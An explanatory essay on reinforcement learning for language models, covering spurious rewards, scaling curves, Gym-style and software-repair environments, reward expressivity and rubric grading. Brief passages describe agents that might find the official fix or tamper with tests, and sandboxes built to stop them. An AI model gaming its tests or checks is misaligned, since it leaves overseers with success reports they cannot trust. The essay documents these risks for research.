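The jump from 3.9 to 92.2 per cent shows how much a more detailed reward can help, but it is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than Clay and colleagues suggest. A model that succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so this problem would have counted as solvable under the pass@k test from the start. In the one case that began at zero, the model earned more and more partial credit but never reached the answer.

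The partial credit also contained information about the solution, since the researchers had to know the five steps in advance. Sun and colleagues gave their model less help, because a count of passed tests doesn't show how to write the program. Researchers can't list the steps in advance for an open problem, because nobody has solved it yet.

### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already knows, it might work even with a poor reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

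| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers produced a gain only 7.7 points larger than rewarding answers at random. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

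Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent without any training.

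Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explains why random rewards favour some answers over others. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should push each answer up as often as down and have no net effect. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow, which leaves unlikely tokens little room to rise. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a rise of that size would take it above 1. Likely tokens can therefore rise more freely than unlikely ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When the team turned clipping off, accuracy rose or fell by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

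Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had probably seen the test in pretraining, a problem known as contamination. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced none of the problems on a newer test. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it much worse.

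Both explanations may be partly right, since a model can remember test questions and also have a useful tendency to write code. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes it hard to treat the MATH-500 gains as an improvement in mathematics.

Later work found that the results also depended on the choice of prompts. Clay and colleagues got the same improvement from random rewards when they trained the Qwen model on 100 maths prompts, but very little improvement on MATH when they used 10,000 varied conversations. The two prompt sets differed in both size and variety, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of each. OLMo 3's score on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that even the instruction placed before meaningless text changed the outcome for OLMo 2.

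*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the question as unresolved. It lists a third explanation, that strong models in general can gain from random rewards. It also cites evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. A gain by one Qwen model on an old test is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything.

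### How gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RLVR improves with more computing. They measured the average share of correct answers on 1,000 maths problems held back from the training set, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $C$ is the amount of computing used, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that gives half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If the starting rate is 0.30, the ceiling is 0.60 and $B$ is 2, the pass rate at $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.45. Tripling the computing raises the rate to 0.57, and tripling it again adds less than 0.03.

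The paper's recommended method, ScaleRL, followed this curve closely. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 100,000, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

The ceiling moved when the team changed the training method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. So pretraining matters, but a plateau below 1 in one run doesn't show the limit of what the base model could learn.

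The curve describes average accuracy rather than pass@k with many attempts, so it doesn't show whether the extra computing let the model solve new problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears very late in training, beyond most groups' computing budgets. A formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of computing adds the same gain, fitted its runs just as well.

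### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The following month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, which the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

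These proofs rule out the simplest sceptical view, that a language model can only repeat solutions it has read. Nobody had written solutions to these problems, so contamination of the kind found in MATH-500 can't explain the proofs. The problems also go far beyond the school and competition problems used in most pass@k studies.

It is unclear how much of the achievement came from reinforcement learning, because the systems also had newer pretraining, long reasoning and, for Navier–Stokes, thousands of agents working at once. A large search with a reliable checker is close to pass@k, because one correct proof is enough however many attempts fail. A base model with a small chance of finding each step might gain a lot from the same setup, or it might fail because a long proof needs too many correct steps in a row. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the model from before reinforcement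 learning on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts, and none seems to have published such a comparison.

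## What counts as an environment for a language model?

A language model's environment can be as simple as a prompt and a scoring rule, or as complex as a computer with a terminal and thousands of files. Researchers describe both with a software interface that dates from when reinforcement learning focused on games.

### The Gym interface

OpenAI's Gym toolkit used the same two main commands for Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and exercises such as reversing a sequence. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) describe both commands in *OpenAI Gym*. The `reset` command starts a new episode and returns an observation. The `step` command takes the agent's action and returns the next observation, a reward, a true-or-false "done" flag that marks the end of the episode, and a field for other information. A program runs an episode by calling `reset` once and then `step` until "done"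 is true.

Gym specified nothing about the agent, so people could write learning programs in whatever style they liked. It also gave each environment a version number that increased whenever the environment's behaviour changed, which is why Breakout has a v4 and a v5. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's successor.

The `step` function returns the reward, so whoever writes an environment also decides what earns reward. Brockman and colleagues used "environment" to mean a task. That usage continues today, and a laboratory that announces a new environment usually means the prompts, tools and scoring program together.

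| Gym's term | Chat prompt | Maths problem | Software repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Draw a prompt from a dataset | Draw a problem from a dataset | Start a fresh copy of the code and show a bug report |
| Action | The whole reply | The whole solution | Some reasoning and one command |
| Observation after the action | None | None | What the command printed |
| Reward | A reward model's score | 1 if the answer matches the key, otherwise 0 | 1 if all the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
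| Done | After one reply | After one solution | When the agent submits or reaches a limit |

For chat and maths, `step` runs only once. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the model writes 77 in a marked box for a grading program to check. The environment is little more than this grader. In *GEM*, a library of Gym-style environments for language models, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) found that even minor differences in grading code changed maths scores substantially.

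### Fixing a bug, step by step

A software repository uses every part of the interface. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, published the complete design of one such environment, which they used to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Suppose that a calendar library crashes when someone enters 29 February. An episode would go like this:

1. The program starts a container, an isolated computer system inside a larger one, with the library as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The model receives the text of the bug report.
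2. The model writes some reasoning and calls one of three tools. One runs terminal commands, one views and edits files, and one submits the work.
3. The container carries out the command and returns the output. If the model ran a script that triggers the crash, it now sees the error message.
4. The model goes on reading code, editing it and running tests of its own until it submits.
5. A program applies the model's changes to the original library and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the old code. The pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works.
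6. The reward is 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise.

Training then adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It skips the container's output, which the model did not choose.

The designer has to make a decision at almost all of these steps. Song and colleagues dropped bugs that other models had solved in every attempt or in none. They left the network connected so the agent could install packages, but blocked two commands that show a project's history, because the history might reveal the official fix. Each attempt could last up to 150 turns, 90 minutes or 108,000 tokens, and after every command the environment displayed how many turns remained.

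Early in training, about a fifth of attempts hit the time or turn limit, often because the model kept writing and rewriting its own tests. These attempts earned a reward of 0, although 24.3 per cent of them had fixed the bug. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by automatically submitting the unfinished work and giving it half the normal reward if it passed.

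Suppose the model makes four attempts at the calendar bug. One submits a correct fix, one has a correct fix but runs out of turns, and two fail. Song and colleagues combined GRPO with RLOO's baseline, so each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Under the original rule, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the unsubmitted fix gets an advantage of −0.33. Under the new rule, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and its advantage is 0.5 − 0.33 = +0.17. Training now encourages the unsubmitted fix, though much less than the submitted one, whose advantage is +0.83.

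Containers sometimes fail to start because of a hardware fault. A reward of 0 would then penalize the model for a failure it did not cause, so the program leaves these attempts out of the update.

Song and colleagues tested the resulting model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. They list a score of 6.2 per cent for the original Qwen model, measured with different agent software. Most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate recorded attempts by stronger models, which raised its score to 57.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning added another 3.6 points.

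### Reasoning as an action

In step 2 the model writes reasoning before each command, and this reasoning has no effect on the container. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treated such a thought as an action. If $c_t$ is the context, meaning everything the model has read and written so far, an ordinary action $a_t$ leads to an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the next context is $(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ leads to no observation. It changes only the text on which the model bases its next choice, so the next context is $(c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

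A thought can be useful because it changes the probabilities of later actions. Suppose an agent in a text game needs a pepper shaker and gives the right command a probability of 5 per cent. If it first writes that pepper shakers are usually on countertops, the probability rises to 60 per cent. An agent that writes such a thought half the time will choose the right command 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5 per cent of the time. A reward for finding the shaker then makes both the thought and the command more likely, because the policy gradient covers both.

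This works only if the policy already connects thoughts with actions. A network with random weights would write gibberish, which would take up time without making the right command more likely. The number of possible thoughts is also unlimited, and Yao and colleagues say that learning in such a space "requires strong language priors". Pretraining supplies these priors, because human writing is full of reasoning followed by conclusions. DQN had no comparable action, since every button it pressed went to the game.

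*ReAct* tested the idea mostly by prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without reinforcement learning. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the model beat earlier agents by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Those agents had been trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on 1,000 to 100,000 tasks.

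The results on factual questions were more mixed. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model answered 25.7 per cent correctly when it only searched, 27.4 per cent when it reasoned and searched, and 29.4 per cent when it only reasoned. When it only reasoned, it invented more facts, which caused 56 per cent of its failures in a sample the researchers read. When it also searched, invented facts caused none of the sampled failures, but the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches.

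### From WebGPT to coding agents

Language models were trained in many-step environments before ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, look for a phrase and save quotations. After at most 100 commands, it had to write an answer from its saved quotations. Each command started with a fresh context, so the model's only record of earlier steps was a written summary of the session.

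GPT-3 had not been trained on the format of the commands, so people first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations. The team then collected 21,500 comparisons between answers, trained a reward model on most of them, and ran PPO with the reward model's score at the end of each episode and a KL penalty. Because browsing was slow, the team followed each session with 15 short episodes in which the model only wrote an answer from the same quotations, which roughly doubled sample efficiency.

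Reinforcement learning helped only slightly. People preferred its answers to the imitation model's 58 per cent of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitation model and keeping the one with the highest reward score did better, at 68 per cent. Nakano and colleagues suggest that because the web is unpredictable, it helps to visit many sites and judge afterwards which were useful. They did not use reinforcement learning in the models they evaluated in full.

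InstructGPT and R1-Zero were trained on single replies, but many-step environments returned from 2024 and gave models the tools people use at work. *SWE-agent* (2024) connected a model to a code repository through a set of commands, and a user could switch to another project or programming language by changing the file that defines the container. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) provided 2,438 real programming tasks, with tests, for training. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) put a real browser and a chat window behind the standard Gym commands. In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model scroll, click and type directly on web pages, which earlier systems had converted to plain text.

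This is close to what OpenAI attempted with Universe in 2016, but with a pretrained policy.

### Why long episodes are hard to learn from

Long software tasks raise the same credit assignment problem as Dota 2. By the tenth command, a model making four attempts at a task will have opened different files and made different edits in each, so GRPO's group average is little help in judging whether one attempt's tenth command was good.

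Restarting from every turn would give a proper baseline, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns. Sampling sixteen continuations at each of ten turns would take 16^10 attempts, or about a trillion. Most researchers therefore treat the whole interaction as one action and give every turn the same advantage, including the turns that went wrong.

Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative that goes back to REINFORCE. Their method gives each turn its own return, the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, then subtracts the mean over all turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. If an agent playing Sudoku earns 1 for a correct digit on its first turn and nothing on the next two, the returns are 1, 0 and 0, so only the first turn gets credit, whereas GRPO would credit all three.

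In a comparison of algorithms on eight environments, GRPO did reasonably well on the single-turn tasks but fell behind on Sudoku and a number-guessing game, which both gave rewards at every turn. PPO, which learns a value function, did best on Sudoku and poorly on Minesweeper. The new method matched or beat the others in almost every environment. But it can't solve the problem for the calendar bug, because with a single reward at the end and no discount, every turn has the same return, and the method can't distinguish good commands from bad ones.

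A discount discourages an agent from wasting turns. In a guessing game, the agent looks for a number from 1 to 50 and is told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Without a discount, finding the number in 15 guesses is worth as much as finding it in 6. With a discount of 0.9, the first guess has a return of 0.59 if the agent needs 6 guesses and 0.23 if it needs 15. Agents trained with a lower discount factor moved towards binary search, which halves the range each time and needs about 5.6 guesses.

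Training can also break down altogether. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks: choosing between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and WebShop. On the gambles and Sokoban, scores rose and then collapsed. The models' varied reasoning had turned into a few stock phrases, a failure the team called the Echo Trap. Warning signs usually appeared before a collapse. In one run on the frozen lake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

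A model learns little from a task when all its attempts earn similar rewards, so Wang and colleagues kept only the tasks whose rewards varied most. With PPO on the frozen lake, dropping the quarter of attempts with the least varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it. Training on WebShop never collapsed, probably because the model was already fairly good at the task.

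The models' reasoning tended to get shorter during training. In Sokoban, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, and models trained without reasoning did about as well. R1-Zero's answers, by contrast, had grown longer under an equally simple reward. The tasks may explain the difference, since reasoning that helps with a competition problem may not help with pushing a box. Model size may also explain it, since the models in the Sokoban tests had only 0.5 billion weights.

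Nvidia avoided long episodes in part of its training with a method called PivotRL. It takes a recording of an expert's work, picks out moments where the model's next action is uncertain, and rewards the model for choosing an action similar to the expert's. Each decision gets its own reward, so the model doesn't have to finish the task. But the method needs expert recordings, and it may give no reward to an unusual action that would have worked.

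### How laboratories build and share environments

Working containers are scarcer than bug reports because old projects depend on particular versions of other software and have their own ways of running tests. Alongside its ready-made tasks, SWE-Gym released 64,689 issues without containers. *SWE-Hub* (2026) uses two AI agents to build containers, one to set up the project and the other to get its tests to run. A container counts as ready when the tests run, whether or not they pass, because some should fail until someone fixes the bug. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports a store of more than 20,000 container images with projects already installed.

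Nvidia has documented its environments in unusual detail. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time, that trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets. These covered maths with and without a Python interpreter, formal proofs, programming, science, puzzles, long documents, instruction following, safety, and tool and terminal use. Nvidia puts the total at about 1.2 million rollouts. The main stage used 256 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 4,096 rollouts per update, so 1.2 million would allow only about 290 updates.

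The team trained on all the environments at once, because training on one at a time made the model much worse at other things. The exception was software tasks, which took so long that they would have delayed everything else, so the team trained on them in a separate stage. A final stage of RLHF followed.

The shared software, NeMo Gym, divides the work among three kinds of server. An agent server runs the episode, a model server produces the text, and a resource server calculates the reward. A researcher can therefore replace the scoring program without changing the rest. Nvidia uses "verifier" more broadly than usual, to mean anything that produces the score, including reward models and language models acting as judges.

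An environment also has to protect the computer it runs on. Nvidia's containers shared an operating system kernel with the training machines, so an agent that ran a command to stop all running programs could have shut down its own training run. Nvidia's team blocked such commands and returned an error message suggesting safer ones.

The harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and its tools, also affects performance. Nemotron 3 Super solved 60.5 per cent of SWE-bench problems with one harness and 53.7 per cent with another, even though its training had imitated the tool formats of several harnesses. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trains models inside an unmodified coding harness. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* similarly used the same tools for searching and reading company filings in training and testing for financial research.

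### Comparison with Atari

Training environments have become much more varied. Agent57 trained separately on each of 57 games, while Song and colleagues used about 13,000 container images to train a single network. That figure somewhat overstates the variety, because all the tasks came from Python projects, and one of the four collections took its 4,578 tasks from just ten of them.

Rollouts now take much longer than they used to. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), small models took 250 to 277 seconds per attempt at a software task, and the tests took about 15 seconds more. Song and colleagues needed 128 attempts per update, which would take more than nine hours if run one after another, so laboratories run hundreds at a time. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the container with a trained network that predicts what each command would print and whether the tests would pass. This saves money but makes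 the reward less reliable. When Song and colleagues used the network to choose between finished fixes, it agreed with the real tests roughly three-quarters of the time.

Even real tests are less reliable than an Atari score. They can miss mistakes, and a model may find the official fix or tamper with the tests. *LEGO-RL* hides the project's history while the agent works and restores it, if needed, for the final check. It also controls network access from a separate program that the agent can't modify.

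The new environments are far closer to real use than games like Breakout, since people are paid to fix bugs. They still leave out much of a programmer's job. The user never changes the request halfway through, and the reward does not depend on whether a colleague could understand the code. SWE-Gym's tasks also come from proposed changes that programmers had already written, so someone had worked out what needed doing before the model began.

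## Is the reward still the statement of the task?

A coding agent is given its task in a bug report and rewarded for passing a set of tests. People write both, and either can fail to match what the programmer wanted. In Go, by contrast, the rule that scores the finished board also defines winning, so AlphaZero's reward was a complete statement of its task. The network needed no separate instructions because it could only play Go.

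A language model does a different job for every prompt and has to work out from the words what the job is. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $k$ anything the grader has that the model lacks, such as an answer key, hidden tests or a marking scheme. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,k)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y, k)\big]$$

The policy depends only on $x$, while the reward also depends on $k$. The formula has no term for what the user wanted, so that affects training only if someone managed to put it into $x$ or $k$.

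One result is that the model learns to guess what $k$ usually contains. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a report from a company that trains models for office work, gives the example of a user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies. The user meant the top ten by revenue, but market value would also be a fair reading. Suppose the hidden standard ranks companies by revenue 60 per cent of the time and by market value otherwise. Always choosing revenue earns 0.6 on average, while choosing it 60 per cent of the time earns 0.52. Unless the standard gives credit for asking, asking the user which they meant earns 0, so training would teach the model to assume revenue and never ask.

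### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the classic statement that a reward can capture any task. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) claimed that in a rich enough environment, maximising even a simple reward would require perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities. This is a claim about what an agent would learn by pursuing a reward, whereas Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. For example, an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually run a pebble-collecting company.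 The paper's main evidence was AlphaZero, which learned openings, attack and defence from wins and losses alone.

Silver and colleagues noted that a designer can always induce a behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding each grammatical sentence, but their own hypothesis was much stronger. Language model post-training is closer to the weaker claim, because pretraining supplies most of the general abilities and designers then write separate rewards for thousands of particular tasks.

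In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argued for keeping several rewards separate rather than using a single number. Whether one number is enough is partly a mathematical question.

### A task that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separated what a task is from how a designer conveys it. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, a learning agent. They asked whether Alice can have a task that no Markov reward function would convey. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier.

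A version of one of their examples needs only two rooms. The agent passes through both and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the task is to press one of each colour. Let $u$ be the reward for a press in the first room and $v$ the reward for a press in the second. Then

$$(u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{blue}}) + (u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{red}}) = (u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{red}}) + (u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{blue}})$$

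because both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two correct sequences earn 10 each, the two wrong ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of the wrong ones earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards puts both correct sequences ahead of both wrong ones. "Always move in the same direction", on a grid where the agent knows only its position, is impossible to express for a similar reason.

Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be working in.

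The button task becomes easy to express as a reward if the second room displays the colour of the first press, since the reward can then be 1 for pressing a different colour. Language models usually have this kind of record already, because the context contains everything written so far and the grader normally reads the finished reply. The grader can therefore reward a reply for using the same spelling convention throughout, which it couldn't do if it scored each word separately.

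A task is harder to state as a reward when it concerns many replies at once. Suppose users ask a model to flip a fair coin. A model that answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time earns the average of the two rewards. Always giving the answer with the higher reward earns at least as much, so no reward for single replies can make the fair coin the only best policy. Political even-handedness is similar, because judging whether two users with opposite views get equally good answers requires comparing the answers.

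### Conditions for the hypothesis to hold

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what goals must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward and a discount that match the preferences exist if and only if five conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
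- **Transitivity.** Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

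The value of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ acts as the discount. The button task violates the last condition. The designer wants blue after red and red after blue, so the first press can reverse a preference, which multiplying by a $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 cannot do.

Practical goals often violate the independence axiom. Suppose a law firm wants the most useful assistant that makes serious errors in no more than 10 per cent of its replies. Assistant A has a usefulness of 5 and an error rate of 10 per cent, while assistant B has a usefulness of 8 and an error rate of 20 per cent, so the firm must choose A. Now suppose that half of all requests go to a system that always refuses, with a usefulness of 0 and no errors. Choosing A then gives an overall usefulness of 2.5 and an error rate of 5 per cent,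 while choosing B gives a usefulness of 4 and an error rate of 10 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Maximising a single expected reward can't produce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general.

Completeness is also a strong assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode a goal only if all the goal's parts can be compared with one another. A designer may have no settled view of how much privacy to give up for a more personal answer, but a reward that covers both has to set a specific trade-off between them.

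Using several rewards avoids some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can always pick out a chosen set of deterministic policies. In the button example, one reward could be red presses minus blue presses and the other blue minus red, with neither allowed to fall below 0. But GRPO and similar algorithms need one number per reply to compute an advantage, so somebody usually has to decide how to combine the rewards.

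### Ways to state a task to a language model

Developers have used several kinds of statement, and information can disappear between each of them and the reward.

| Statement | Who writes it | What the model sees | What the grader sees | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with an answer key | A user or problem setter | The prompt | The final answer and the key | The quality of everything before the answer |
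| Instructions to labellers | The developer | The prompt | Labellers see the instructions and the replies; the reward model sees only the prompt and a reply | The reasons for each choice, and anything labellers overlook |
| Written principles | The developer | The prompt | An AI judge sees a principle and two replies | How to weigh one principle against another |
| Rubric for one task | An expert or another model | The prompt and any files | A judge sees the rubric and the reply | Any merit or fault that the rubric doesn't list |

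The prompt is the only statement of the task that the model always has when someone uses it. The others have to shape its behaviour through training.

Labellers' choices can differ from what their instructions meant, and a reward model can introduce further differences when it learns to predict those choices. The copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries probably arose at the labelling stage, since the instructions never mentioned copying.

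Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced much of the human judging with written principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes these as a written "constitution". In the first part of training, the model criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies in light of the principles, then learns to imitate the rewritten versions. The second part is reinforcement learning:

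1. The model writes two replies to a prompt.
2. Another language model receives both replies and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and gives a probability that each reply is better.
3. A reward model trains on these probabilities, along with human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score, as in ordinary RLHF.

This made the standard much easier to inspect and change, since a developer could edit a sentence and generate new labels without retraining a team of contractors. But the reward model learns an average over the principles. If the judge gives the first reply a probability of 0.9 under 12 principles and 0.2 under the other four, the average is 0.725, so the first reply wins even if it seriously violates one of those four. The labels also depend on how the judge interprets the wording, including any errors or biases in that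 interpretation.

Researchers have used rubrics widely as rewards since 2025, and each rubric is specific to one task. Paper Instruments recommends that each criterion test a single proposition, which a language model then judges met or unmet. The hard part is writing a criterion that accepts good answers and rejects incomplete ones. One of the company's examples is a note that must tell a board what it can approve now and what still needs clearance from lawyers. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects two of three good answers, while requiring "a useful forecast update" accepts all three but also accepts three incomplete ones. The criterion that works requires the note to state both what the board can approve and what still needs clearance, in any wording.

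### Grading a legal memo

Suppose a lawyer asks for a short memo on whether a client can end a lease after a flood, and attaches the lease. The model receives the request and the lease, but not the rubric below. It writes three memos. Memo A is brief and correct. Memo B quotes the right clause but miscounts the days and wrongly concludes that the client can leave at once. Memo C is correct and thorough, but cites a court case that doesn't exist.

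| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause allowing termination after 90 days of closure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concludes that the client can't leave yet, after only 62 days | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains that termination requires written notice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions the reduced rent during closure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separates what needs the landlord's consent from what doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
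| **Reward (points divided by 10)** | | **0.8** | **0.7** | **1.0** |

The average reward is 0.83. With the group average as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.03 for A, −0.13 for B and +0.17 for C. Training therefore makes only memo C more probable, and C contains the invented case, which could get the lawyer into serious trouble. The rubric's author may have thought it too obvious to mention that cases should be real.

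The rubric could deduct 5 points for an invented source. Memo C's reward would then fall to 0.5, the average would fall to 0.67, and the advantages would become +0.13, +0.03 and −0.17. Training would now discourage the invented case, but it would also slightly encourage memo B, whose main conclusion is wrong. Memo B earns 0.7 because the rubric lets four lesser points compensate for the one the lawyer most needs. Giving no reward to a memo with the wrong conclusion would fix this, but it would also remove the partial credit that helps a model learn when it rarely gets everything right.

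The lawyer's request never mentioned rent, but a model trained on many such rubrics may learn to do so anyway, because rubrics tend to give credit for extra relevant points. That could make the model a better legal assistant or make every memo too long, depending on whether any criterion rewards brevity.

### Results on tasks without a checkable answer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether the kind of reasoning R1-Zero learned on maths would help with requests such as meal plans and essay outlines. Their models reasoned at length before replying, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored only the reply. They trained with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests. For comparison, they trained matching models the same way but without the reasoning.

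These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both trained versions first learned to imitate about 6,000 replies from a Google model.

| Version | WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | IFBench (following instructions) | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.0 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 36.4 |
| Trained without reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 21.1 | 31.8 |
| Trained with reasoning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.1 | 34.0 |

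Reasoning helped with chat, and Bhaskar and colleagues' final model beat GPT-4o on both chat tests shown. Their models also scored 10 to 25 points higher on average in chat and creative writing than similar models trained mainly on maths and other reasoning problems.

But language models judge both chat tests, and the trained models improved far less elsewhere. They did slightly worse than the original at following instructions and recalling facts. The reward model may have taught them mostly to write replies that judges rate highly. A reader's opinion is a large part of what matters in a meal plan, but a much smaller part in a legal memo.

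Paper Instruments used rubrics for finance, law, consulting and operations, and had models generate both the tasks and the criteria. The resulting model, Ultramarine 1 Flash, scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the open model it started from across six tests of office work, while writing 6.5 per cent fewer tokens. On the company's own test it outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5. A model trained on the company's rubrics may have an advantage on that test, since the same people decided what counts as good work in both.

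The company chose generated tasks because real requests leave too much unstated and expert-written tasks are too expensive. Because a model writes the rubrics, no lawyer or accountant needs to define good work for a given task, and any mistake in the model's definition can carry over into the reward.

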